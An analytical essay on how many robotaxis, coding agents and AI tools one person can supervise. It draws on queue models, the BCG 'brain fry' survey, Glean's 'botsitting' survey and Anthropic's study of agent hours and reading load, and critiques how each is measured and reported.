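The assistants answer questions from the cars and do not watch them drive. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says that a car sends a question when it meets an ambiguous situation, and an assistant typically answers within seconds and returns to a general pool. Some questions are only about whether the car is clean or occupied, while others ask for a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself throughout and may reject the advice. Waymo adds that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before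 anyone answers. The fleet was providing 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for every hour that an assistant was on duty, so a ride took less than two minutes of an assistant's time on average, even if the assistants were always busy.

Sharing requests also helps. In the queue above, two people with five agents each would keep 6.4 agents running. If both could answer any of the ten agents, they would keep 6.8 running, and the average wait would fall from about 6 minutes to 4, because neither person would sit idle while the other had a backlog. Sharing works for questions that any trained assistant can answer, such as whether a lane is blocked, but less well when only one person knows what the agent is supposed to achieve.

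Outsiders can't calculate the neglect time of these cars because all seven companies refused to disclose how often the cars ask for help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, so a quick answer can still be wrong. Waymo's fleet has since grown to 3,500 vehicles as of June, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). Dividing that number by the February staffing figure would be misleading, since Waymo expects its staffing to change as its cars ask for help less often.

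Chinese operators each supervise fewer vehicles, though their jobs differ. According to Human Progress, a website about technological and social progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. The regulators were concerned about both safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers, so the rule was not purely an estimate of how many vehicles one person could supervise. Human Progress also reports that Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, had one operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025 and aimed for one per 30 by the end of that year.

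At Baidu, another Chinese operator, remote staff can steer, brake and accelerate a car with vehicle-like controls, according to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A car driven this way has a neglect time close to zero, so one person can drive only one at a time and fan-out is about 1. Baidu's staff can each support several cars only if they rarely have to drive them. Tesla also allows remote driving, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Its staff otherwise work through a queue of help requests.

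Requests arrive independently in the queue model, but one cause can stop many machines at once, so a ratio that works on an ordinary day can fail badly. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, when Pony.ai's cars pulled over together. A remote assistant spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers inside. In Wuhan, nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). If one person looks after 30 cars, all 30 stall together, and each takes five minutes to deal with, the last car waits almost two and a half hours.

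Companies can prepare for this by keeping staff in reserve or by running fewer vehicles. Zoox, another American robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can call in more people, move work to another centre, or make fewer robotaxis available. Few people who run software agents have a similar rule for pausing some of them when too many questions arrive.

### How many coding agents developers run

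Software developers choose how many agents to run, and most run few at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of usage records, about 19 million rows, from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At their peak, 84% of users had one or two sessions active at once, 11.4% had three, and 4.7% had four or more. Only 6.1% of all active time involved more than one agent, and even the users who reached four or more spent over 80% of their active time running just one.

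Jellyfish Research concludes that human attention is the limit. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit others. A developer may have only one task worth giving to an agent, or may not know how to run several without conflicts between their changes. The median user who never ran two sessions at once was active for only 0.7 hours that month, so many of the 84% had barely used the tool. The number of agents people ran is therefore weak evidence of how many they could have run.

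The records also count only active agents, which excludes any that are open but waiting for their user. Someone who moves between five sessions, each of which stops after a minute or two, can therefore appear in the data as a user of one agent. The queue predicts this for agents with short neglect times. If an agent runs for two minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one person can keep only one running on average, however many are open.

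Users who reached four or more sessions made a median of 2.3 code commits an hour, compared with a median of zero for single-agent users. They were also active for a median of 32.5 hours in the month. Experienced and enthusiastic developers probably both use the tool more and run more agents, so the comparison doesn't show that extra agents made anyone more productive.

The records are also limited because they come from one product, leave out agents that a session starts by itself, and cannot distinguish several sessions on one project from several separate projects. Jellyfish sells software for managing engineering teams, and its study ends by calling for better tools to coordinate agents. The company therefore has an interest in presenting attention as the obstacle, which makes its explanation of the percentages less useful than the percentages themselves.

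### What raises the number

A person can supervise more agents if each one runs for longer or needs less time per interaction. In the queue example, doubling the run to 40 minutes or halving the interaction to two and a half minutes raises the ceiling from 4 running agents to 8. With ten agents, either change raises the average number running from 4 to 7. Shorter interactions reduce the wait more, from 25 minutes to 6 rather than 12, because the person gets through the queue faster. Where delays matter, a firm may gain more by making its agents' questions easier to answer than by making the agents more independent.

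Neglect time and interaction time are not independent. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that can reason over long periods if its operator describes the world to it in formal logic. Its neglect time would be long, but writing the description might take so much effort that the robot needed more attention than before. A coding agent that runs for twice as long may produce twice as much code to read. If the interaction time also doubles, the ceiling stays at 4.

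Longer neglect time also helps little if it comes from working more slowly. When Olsen and Wood slowed their simplest robots to a third of their top speed, people kept 2.5 of them moving instead of 0.9. The number moving multiplied by their speed was almost the same in both cases, about 7.6 and 8.0. The slower robots needed attention less often, but together they covered no more ground. Counting the agents one person can supervise is therefore of little use without also measuring the work they finish.

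Agents can lengthen their neglect time by learning to handle the questions they ask most often. At Motional, a robotaxi company that also answered Markey, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, after the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these percentages do not show how far the total fell.

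Ranking requests by urgency reduces the harm caused by waiting. Suppose three agents are waiting for a person's help, and each needs five minutes. Each minute of waiting does 10 units of harm for the agent repairing a payment system and 1 unit for each of the other two. If the person helps them in order of arrival and the payment agent came last, the total harm is 105 units. If the person helps the payment agent first, the total is 15. The person works for 15 minutes either way. When requests are equally urgent, taking the quickest one first shortens the average wait.

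A person or system has to do the ranking, and that can also take attention. One tool that Cummings and Mitchell tested highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once and suggested schedule changes. Operators who had it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. In the harder session, they left aircraft waiting in the queue as long as operators who had only the plain table.

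## Do people get less done when they use more tools?

Workers report getting more done with three AI tools than with one, but somewhat less with four or more. This finding comes from a single survey, which cannot show whether the extra tools caused the drop. Older research on interruptions and switching between applications helps explain how more tools could slow people down, but in one of those experiments, people who were interrupted finished sooner.

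### The Boston Consulting Group survey

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. Four of the six authors work at Boston Consulting Group and the other two at the University of California, Riverside. Respondents rated how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that AI tools had raised their overall productivity. Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives the average scores.

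| AI tools used at the same time | Average agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | |
| 2 | 3.8 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4.1 | +0.3 |
| 4 or more | 3.7 | −0.4 |

People with four or more tools still scored higher than people with one. Their average was also above the middle of the scale, so they leaned towards saying AI had helped them. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, writes that productivity "plummeted" at four tools, but that word is too strong for a drop of 0.4 points.

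In the same survey, people who did a lot of direct monitoring of their AI tools reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did little, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. Fatigue was also more common among people who said AI had increased their workload. Bedard and her co-authors think monitoring and increased workload act together, because a person has to follow more outcomes from more tools in the same number of hours.

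They call the resulting exhaustion "brain fry". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. Respondents had to say whether they had ever had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, so they were judging the cause of their tiredness as well as its presence. The share ranged from 6% in legal roles to 26% in marketing. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* gives Bedard's explanation that quality in marketing is more subjective, so people find it harder to decide when a piece of content is finished. Marketing staff may also use more AI than lawyers do.

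### The 39% figure

The survey found that workers who reported brain fry made 39% more major errors than those who did not. The comparison does not involve the number of tools, but the figure is often applied to the wrong groups. Gadget Review's *AI Brain Fry*, for instance, claims that workers who manage four or more AI systems make 39% more major errors than colleagues with fewer. UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026), which interviews Kellerman, one of the survey's authors, reports the comparison correctly.

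| Result | Group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points lower on the productivity question | Users of four or more AI tools | Users of three |
| 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue, 19% more information overload | People whose AI tools need a lot of oversight | People whose tools need little |
| 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors, 39% more major errors | People who reported brain fry | People who did not |
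| 15% lower burnout | People who use AI to take over routine tasks | People who do not |

Respondents rated how often they made mistakes, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI 'Brain Fry,' Report Finds*, so the error figures are self-reported. People with brain fry scored 39% higher for major mistakes. At most about 208 of the 1,488 respondents were in that group. Mental exhaustion may well cause mistakes, but people who have recently made a serious mistake may also be more likely to describe themselves as overwhelmed.

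### Less burnout from routine work

People who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than others, but their mental fatigue was no lower. Burnout scales mostly measure emotional and physical exhaustion. Brain fry is a strain on attention and memory, and Kellerman told Isarta that it goes away when people take a break. Handing over dull work may therefore make a job more pleasant without leaving more attention for supervising tools.

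Other research finds more burnout among heavy AI users. The Work Forward cites a study at Upwork, a freelancing platform, in which the top AI users had burnout rates 88% higher and were twice as likely to quit. Both results could be right if heavy users mostly use AI to add work and only some people use it to remove work.

### Does the limit of three tools hold up?

The productivity question measures how strongly people agree that AI helped, not how much it helped. Someone certain of a 5% improvement may answer 5, while someone who suspects a 30% improvement may answer 4. The average score can therefore fall even if output does not.

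The number of people who used four or more tools also matters, and neither Isarta nor Search Engine Journal reports it. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one point, a drop of 0.4 could easily arise by chance in a group of 20 but would be unlikely to in a group of 200.

A more serious difficulty is that the survey questioned each person only once, so it compares different people rather than the same person before and after adding a fourth tool. People with heavier or more complicated jobs may use more tools and also feel less productive. Suppose the number of tools makes no difference, and people score 4.2 if their job involves little checking and 3.2 if it involves a lot. If nine in ten users of three tools have jobs that involve little checking, but only half of those with four or more do, the averages are 4.1 and 3.7. These averages match the survey's, although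 the proportions are invented.

The bias could also make the penalty look smaller than it is. Bedard told Axios that the researchers began the work because they saw the problem in people regarded as high performers. If stronger workers take on more tools, their ability would raise the score for people using four or more, and an average worker might lose more than 0.4 points. People who try a fourth tool and find it useless may also drop it, which would leave mostly satisfied users in that group.

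A count of tools also does not measure how much attention each one needs. A person who runs ten sessions of one coding agent may count as a user of one tool, while someone with a translator, a transcriber, a spelling checker and a search assistant has four tools that need almost no supervision. The Work Forward nevertheless applies the result to agents, warning managers of adverse effects from three agents onwards. The survey's chart counts tools, so it does not support a limit on agents.

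One tool can be enough to overload a person. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) attributes the strain of AI-assisted software work to judging and discarding several plausible suggestions, and to prompting the system again until one is good enough. A developer in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) found that reviewing and debugging generated code was often more exhausting than writing it, while other participants in that study reported no difficult experience with AI. A curve that plots only the number of tools would not show these differences between people and tasks.

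The employer seems to matter at least as much as oversight. Mental fatigue was 28% lower among respondents who felt their organization valued work-life balance, and 15% lower among those whose managers took time to answer questions about AI. Both differences are larger than the 12% difference associated with heavy oversight. Respondents rated both their employer and their own fatigue, so someone having a bad month may have rated everything harshly, which would exaggerate all of these links.

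The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* adds that the strain may pass as people adapt to new tools, and that BCG itself advises companies on AI projects. This commercial interest doesn't clearly favour one result, because BCG benefits if companies buy AI and if they believe they need help redesigning work around it.

### Switching between applications

Before agents, people complained that companies owned too many applications. *How Much Time and Energy Do We Waste Toggling Between Applications?* (Murty, Dadlani and Das, 2022) puts the number in the thousands for large organizations and in the tens or hundreds for smaller ones, without giving a source. A company's total is a poor guide to how many applications one employee uses in a day, because most people never open most of them. In their most extreme example, people at a consumer goods company switched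 about 350 times between 22 applications and websites to complete one supply-chain transaction. *What Is AI Workflow Fragmentation?*, by WalkMe, which sells software that guides people through other applications, gives an average of 2.88 applications per task.

Murty and his co-authors used software that recorded how 137 people in 20 teams at three large companies moved between applications. The data covered about 3,200 working days, mostly in back-office jobs such as finance and recruitment. People switched nearly 1,200 times a day and took a little over two seconds each time to reorient themselves. That adds up to just under four hours a week, or 9% of their working time. After 65% of switches, they switched again within 11 seconds.

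The two seconds are an estimate of lost time, and the study did not compare the output of people who used many applications with that of people who used few. The number of switches also depends on how a job is divided between applications. Copying fifty figures one at a time from one program to another takes about a hundred switches, even though it involves only two programs. Some switching is therefore part of the work, as Murty and colleagues accept. Two of them work at Soroco, which builds the recording software, and they recommend that companies invest in such software.

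The time lost per switch matters more than the number of switches. If regaining an agent's context takes two minutes, as in the earlier queue example, returning to agents twenty times a day takes 40 minutes, as much as 1,200 two-second switches between applications. A worker with four agents could therefore lose as much time as a worker with dozens of applications, but would look much less distracted in a log of switches.

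More recent records come from companies that sell time-saving software. *The Hidden Cost of Context Switching* (Davis, 2026) reports 559 switches a day among up to 6,400 users of Rize, an automatic time tracker, between January and March 2026. That is less than half of the earlier figure, but the users and the software both differ, so switching has not necessarily declined. In a survey described in *Workers say AI and tech overload is making them less productive* (Stoller, 2025), more than half of workers thought disconnected software made them less productive.

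In *Digital Fragmentation and Generative AI Use Across 103 Million Application Events*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) analysed a far larger dataset, with second-by-second records from 1,017 employees at eight organizations. Day-to-day changes in the same person's work explained 44.6% of the variation in how fragmented it was, lasting differences between people explained 35.8%, and differences between organizations explained 19.6%. A company's set of applications changes slowly, so it cannot account for most of the day-to-day variation. Work was more fragmented on days with more email, chat and similar communication than usual.

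In the same records, people used generative AI on their more fragmented days, but in the period after using it they worked in fewer applications and stayed in each one longer. This counts against the idea that AI tools break up work. A survey taken at the end of such a day would link AI with distraction, even if people had turned to AI to cope with the distraction. The records do not show whether people also finished more.

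### Interruptions

Every tool that requires a decision interrupts its user's work. Gloria Mark, who studies how people use computers at work, measured such interruptions long before agents existed. She told Gallup that her team shadowed 36 managers, analysts, engineers and software developers for three days and timed everything they did to the second. In related fieldwork, Mark and González found that people spent about three minutes on a task before switching, and a little over two minutes on any one electronic tool or paper document. They worked on an average of ten projects or areas of responsibility.

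Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, observed 24 office workers and found that 57% of their larger pieces of work were interrupted. People usually resumed the work the same day, but only after more than two other activities. Mark's research also found that people took about 23 minutes to return to interrupted work. Writers often cite this figure as the time a person needs to refocus, but people were usually doing something else in the meantime, so counting all 23 minutes as lost would greatly exaggerate the time lost to an interruption.

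Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had people answer emails in a simulated office and interrupted some of them from time to time (DX, *The cost of interrupted work*). The interrupted group finished in less time, with no difference in quality, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. The BCG respondents who felt productive and exhausted at once fit this pattern. It suggests that strain may rise well before output falls, so a firm that watches only output would notice the problem late.

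Another experiment found the opposite effect on speed. In Conard and Marsh's *Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Completion Time*, 110 undergraduates did a jigsaw puzzle. Those who worked without interruption were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. The difference between one and several interruptions was not statistically significant. Perhaps people can hurry through emails more easily than through a puzzle, where they have to remember what they have already tried. Supervising an agent on a difficult job seems closer to the puzzle. If the first interruption causes most of the delay, though, a fourth tool would slow people down less than the first, which would not fit a sharp limit at three.

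### How AI tools add to the workload

Tools can also lead people to take on more work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied this at an American technology company of about 200 people. Ye told Counts that she was regularly on site, watched how people worked, attended meetings and interviewed more than 40 employees. Mindful Leader's *The Cost of AI* (2026) reports that the fieldwork took place two days a week from April to December 2025. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them, according to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*.

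Ye described three changes. People took on tasks that had belonged to someone else or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so their breaks shrank. They also worked on several things at once, and some ran multiple agents while reviewing code or sitting in a meeting. According to *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), employees completed more work and a wider variety of it. One of them had expected to save time but found that "you just work the same amount or even more".

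The study covers one company and has no comparison group, and Ranganathan and Ye describe it as research in progress. It can show how intensification happens, but not how common it is or how much of it AI causes. Rogelberg reports that the extra workload reduced efficiency in the long run. Ye more cautiously claims that constant switching and less recovery can impair judgement over time, and that companies may struggle to tell real gains from an unsustainable pace.

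Their account complicates the objection that people with heavier jobs use more tools, because tools may also make a job heavier. Adjusting the BCG scores for workload would remove the effect of heavy jobs on tool use, but it would also remove part of the harm that the tools cause from the estimate. The survey collected answers only once, so it cannot separate the two effects.

### Studies that find a gain

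The best evidence of a gain comes from an experiment that added one tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, followed 6,000 workers for six months. Half of them, chosen at random, received an AI tool that ran inside the email, document and meeting software they already used. Those who used it spent about three hours a week less on email, a reduction of 25%. The average saving among everyone with access, including people who ignored the tool, was 1.4 hours a week. Random assignment rules out the explanation that better or busier workers chose the tool. However, the tool may have required less switching than a separate application would, because it ran inside familiar software, and time saved on email does not necessarily mean more finished work.

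The Work Forward cites contrary figures from ActivTrak, a maker of software that tracks employees' computer use. Among AI users, time spent on email, messaging and administrative tools more than doubled, and uninterrupted work fell by 9%. The email experiment is better evidence of the tool's own effect because it used random assignment. The records of Vaid and Whillans suggest that people may turn to AI because they are busy, and a comparison without random assignment would then count their busyness as an effect of the tool.

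Studies of programmers also find gains, but on weak measures. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares developers' logs over time. Characters typed per device rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among others, and 82.3% of survey respondents said that AI had made them more productive. More typing may mean more software, or longer code for the same result. *AI Tools in Software Development* (2026) finds that developers who use AI tools more also report higher productivity, especially in coding, but it relies on developers' perceptions and does not claim that their output rose. It measures use by the range of tasks people do with AI, so a developer could score highly with a single tool.

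None of these studies varied the number of tools while keeping the work the same. They support adding a first AI tool but don't show what happens when someone adds a fourth.

### What experiment would settle it?

Researchers could assign workers at random to use one, two, three, four or six tools on the same set of tasks. Half of each group would have tools that need close supervision, and the other half would have tools that need little. Reviewers would judge the finished work without knowing which group each worker was in, and researchers would adjust the count of usable results for time spent on later repairs. The trial would have to last several months, because people need time to learn a new tool and some faults appear late.

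This design could separate two explanations that are confounded in the BCG survey. If output peaked at three tools in both halves, the limit would come from managing several tools at once, however little checking each one needed. If it peaked at three for closely supervised tools but kept rising past six for the others, the limit would be the hours of attention the tools require, as the cost function assumes. Advice to use no more than three tools would then make people give up useful tools that need little attention.

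A second version of the trial should let workers choose their own tasks, since Ranganathan and Ye found that people with AI tools take on more. Comparing the two versions would show how much of any fatigue comes from extra work and how much from the tools themselves.

The trial would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a drop of 0.4 points takes about 100 people per group, or about 1,000 across ten groups, if answers typically differ from the average by one point. Detecting a 5% difference in finished work would take almost 600 people per group if workers' output typically differs from the average by 30%. Researchers could use fewer people if each person worked with several different numbers of tools in random order.

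A company could run a simpler test with a tool it already plans to buy. It could give the tool first to half of its teams, chosen at random, and compare the two halves' accepted work, repairs and working hours over several months. To test the supposed limit of three tools, the company would need teams that already use three.

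## How much time goes into monitoring automated work?

Office workers estimate from memory that they spend about six hours a week making AI's output usable, including only about two hours supervising it. Session logs at Anthropic don't rely on memory, but they record how long agents wait for people, not how long people spend on agents. Monitoring in the strict sense, watching a tool while it runs, makes up an unknown part of both figures.

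### Glean's survey

The six hours come from Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), a summary of its Work AI Index. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Glean, which sells AI software to companies, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer. Half were in the United States and the rest in Britain and Australia. They reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls "botsitting", or 37% of their time with AI. Producing work with AI took 36%, and learning tools and building agents took the other 27%. These figures imply that they spent about 17 hours a week with AI.

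In Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, the company divides most of that botsitting time between three activities:

- Supplying context (2.3 hours): finding the latest file, explaining who the audience is, or telling the AI whether "Q3" means the fiscal or the calendar quarter.
- Supervising output (2.2 hours): verifying sources, checking assumptions and deciding whether a conclusion holds.
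- Debugging (1.7 hours): rewriting the prompt, changing models or starting again.

All of this is oversight, since supplying context directs the tool and debugging corrects it. But only 2.2 of the 6.4 hours involve judging what the AI produced, and Glean's description suggests that people mostly check finished answers instead of watching the tool work. Quoting 6.4 hours as time spent monitoring AI therefore overstates that time about threefold.

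As a firm adds tools, the time spent giving them context should grow more slowly than the time spent checking their work, because the firm can write down what "Q3" means once for every tool to use.

Glean also found that 77% of AI users worked with several AI tools in a typical week, and 33% with four or more. When the first answer wasn't good enough, 60% ran the same prompt through another tool. People who used several tools were 35% more likely to be frequent botsitters, meaning they spent at least 40% of their time with AI making it usable. This fits the argument that more tools need more oversight, but like the BCG survey, it compares different people. Glean counts switching between tools as botsitting, so people with several tools would score higher even if each tool took no more checking.

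### How much of the saved time is left?

The same workers said that AI saves them about 11 hours a week. Glean subtracts the time spent botsitting, which leaves 4.6 hours, and concludes that more than half of the saving disappears. That is right only if the workers ignored botsitting when they estimated the saving. If they had already subtracted it, the net saving is about 11 hours.

If respondents compared a whole week with AI to a whole week without it, the 11 hours already account for botsitting, and Glean subtracts that time twice. If they meant that AI did work that would have taken them 11 hours by hand, they lost 1.6 hours, because they spent 12.6 hours producing and botsitting to get that work. The survey answers are consistent with a gain of 11 hours, a gain of 4.6 hours or a small loss.

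Glean reports that 75% of workers say AI makes them more productive, but only 13% say it has significantly improved their organization's performance. It attributes the gap partly to botsitting. The two answers are hard to compare, however, because an accounts clerk knows how long an invoice took but may not know whether AI improved the company's results. People may also use the time they save to do more of their own work, which takes a while to affect a whole company, if it ever does.

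Glean stands to gain from its findings more clearly than BCG did from its survey of "brain fry". Glean's software connects AI tools to a company's documents and data, so the case for buying it gets stronger the more time people lose to supplying context. Glean reports that 53% of workers can't reach important information from their AI tools, and that 35% of those with "context-poor" AI clean up after it at least weekly, compared with 24% of others. Surveying 6,000 people doesn't correct for this commercial interest, because a broad definition of botsitting raises the figure for everyone who answers.

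The survey also came just before a sharp rise in the use of agents, at least at Anthropic. Non-technical employees there went from two coding-agent sessions a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Glean's respondents were probably describing mostly assistants that answer a prompt and stop, which need checking but very little monitoring.

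### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of how its own staff work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents can produce. They combined records of employment and Claude use with staff surveys, calendars, internal messages, hiring decisions and 17 interviews with employees (Diario TI, *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*). Two of the four researchers are economists at Anthropic, one is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management and one is a data scientist at the software company Atlassian (NDTV, *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*).

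In March, agents that took instructions from employees and agents that ran without a person in the session together worked more hours than the employees for the first time. By August, the agents that took instructions from employees were alone working six times as many hours as the employees. Financial Express reports that the ratio was 19 to one in research departments.

According to Diario TI, the researchers counted 40 hours a week for each employee. They counted an agent's hours as its running time plus that of any sub-agents it started, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. An agent that runs for an hour alongside five sub-agents therefore adds six hours, although its user has only one conversation to follow. A ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour doesn't mean that each employee supervises six agents or that agents do six times as much work.

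The ratio of agent hours to employee hours limits how much attention each hour of agent work can get. An employee who spent an entire 40-hour week overseeing agents could give each agent hour 10 minutes at six to one, and about three minutes at 19 to one. In March the limit was close to an hour. The lower limit doesn't prove that anyone neglected the agents, because they may never have needed an hour of attention for every hour they ran. But if overseeing an hour of agent work takes more than 10 minutes, the typical employee can no longer do it.

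Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to Diario TI and TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) recounts an interview in which an employee compared agents to small children, because a child who wants a juice box opened sounds just as urgent as one with a bleeding finger. Working out which request matters also takes time, which Olsen and Wood counted as part of interaction time when they studied robots.

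Employees also spend more of their sessions on "meta-work", which means managing agents, such as by writing instructions for them, building tools to track them and monitoring their progress. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The highest share for any group was 29%, in infrastructure, according to Hochstein. His examples of meta-work include an agent that sorts requests from other agents and an employee who writes performance reviews of agents.

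These percentages measure shares of sessions, not hours. If an employee went from 50 sessions a month to 100 over the same period, meta-work rose from 5 sessions to 22, more than fourfold. But Claude does part of the work in each of those sessions, so the employee's own time may have grown much less. The count also excludes time people spend managing agents without Claude, such as reading a long log or discussing it with a colleague. A session spent building a monitoring tool may save many hours of watching later, but it counts the same as a session spent watching.

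In an April 2026 survey, 20% of employees said their work had moved from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees used Claude in 60% of their work, but most thought they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. For most of them, then, roughly 40% or more of their work involved Claude and still needed some supervision.

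*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and that technical staff who don't manage people spent 16% more. Hochstein passes on the researchers' suggestion that engineers now do more strategic work, which requires more conversation. However, the company tripled in size that year, and larger companies usually hold more meetings. Time in meetings counts as oversight only when people use it to direct or check agents' work, and calendar entries rarely show that.

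### Does an idle agent show that attention is scarce?

The 80% looks like strong evidence that people can't keep up, but very different situations can produce it.

- A person uses one agent, which answers in two minutes. The person then reads the answer and thinks about it for eight minutes before replying.
- A person runs 20 agents, each of which works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help. By the earlier queue calculation, only about 4 can run at once, so the other 16 wait.
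- A person gets a useful answer after ten minutes, leaves the session open and writes emails for the next forty.

Agents wait 80% of the time in all three cases. Attention is the limit for the person with one agent and the person with 20, who are both fully occupied, but not for the person writing emails, who has finished with the agent. Shorter answers would help the person with one agent, who spends eight minutes reading, while the person with 20 could close most of the agents and lose almost no output.

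Some of the waiting may happen when nobody is at work. If the researchers counted all the time a session stayed open, evenings and weekends would make up much of the 80%. If they excluded waits of more than 30 minutes, as they did when counting agent hours, the figure would leave out nights but still include short meetings and quick lunches. Either way, the 80% doesn't measure how much of the waiting happened because a person was overloaded.

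Hochstein's more basic objection is that the researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A printer that sits idle for 80% of the day doesn't show that an office has too few people to print things. A waiting agent uses almost no computing power, so the only real drawback is that its task finishes later. That delay may matter a lot for a repair to a payment system, but it doesn't matter for a summary that nobody needs until Friday.

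Running agents can be expensive, however. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) takes its figures from documents that Anthropic filed for its sale of shares. In April 2026, Claude usage by Anthropic's staff, valued at the prices customers pay, exceeded the company's monthly spending on personnel, excluding pay in shares. The value of that usage rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but another firm would have to pay the list prices. A firm that used agents as heavily might run out of money for computing before its staff ran out of attention, and would then have good reason to leave agents idle.

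Output at Anthropic also grew quickly while the agents waited. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits per engineer rose by a factor of about 5.1, contracts processed per legal employee by 3.1 and deals closed per salesperson by 1.7, according to Financial Express. If engineers worked the same hours, they had about 80% less time for each commit, though more commits don't necessarily mean more value. Diario TI reports that the researchers found no difference between human and agent code in several signs of later correction or deletion, but they accept that these signs don't capture every kind of quality.

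Attention has therefore not yet stopped output from rising at Anthropic. The study's claim about the bottleneck is better understood to mean that output would have risen even more if people had had more time for agents. That may well be true, but the 80% figure cannot show how much more. A much more direct test would be to give some teams extra help overseeing agents and compare their finished work with that of other teams.

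### How long would it take to read everything?

Wilmers and colleagues also estimate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein gives the results by department and the assumptions behind them. The researchers took the number of tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text, and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, an hour of reading covers 15,000 words, so the hours can be converted back into a word count.

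| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Implied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

The table shows how long it would take to read all of the agents' output, not how much time people spend reading it. One person couldn't read everything in engineering, which would take 424 hours a week when a week has only 168. Someone who read for ten hours a week would cover 83% of the output in marketing but only about 2% in engineering. People might even spend less time reading in engineering than in marketing, if engineers rely on tests.

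The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. People read code for faults more slowly than they read prose, so 250 words a minute is probably too fast for engineers who check carefully. But much of the 6.4 million words is probably drafts, commands and intermediate notes that no one needs to see. If only a tenth of the text mattered, an engineer would still need 42 hours a week to read it, so the conclusion that engineers can't read everything holds even if the estimate is much too high. Marketing's total is only 12 hours a week, and if half of that text mattered, reading it would take a little over an hour a day.

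An average can also hide large differences within a department. One researcher who leaves dozens of agents running overnight may produce more text than the rest of the team combined. The typical employee would then need much less time than the table suggests. Jellyfish Research recorded similarly uneven use of Claude Code.

Press accounts have misreported both headline numbers. Infobae says non-technical staff spend more than half a working day per week reading, about a fifth of the half week that the researchers report. A summary line accompanying Quiroz-Gutierrez's article gives the 80% as a share of session delays, although the article itself correctly gives it as a share of elapsed time. If it were a share of delays, agents could have been working almost all the time.

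### How far does Anthropic's experience apply elsewhere?

Anthropic's staff build the product they were using, and one described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Few other companies have agents working six hours for every hour of an employee's time, so at most of them each employee probably has less output to check. But employees elsewhere may need longer to oversee each agent, because they know less about its weaknesses and can't build a monitoring tool in an afternoon. The study can't show which difference is larger. Wilmers and colleagues caution that many of Anthropic's practices can't be copied across the economy, according to NDTV.

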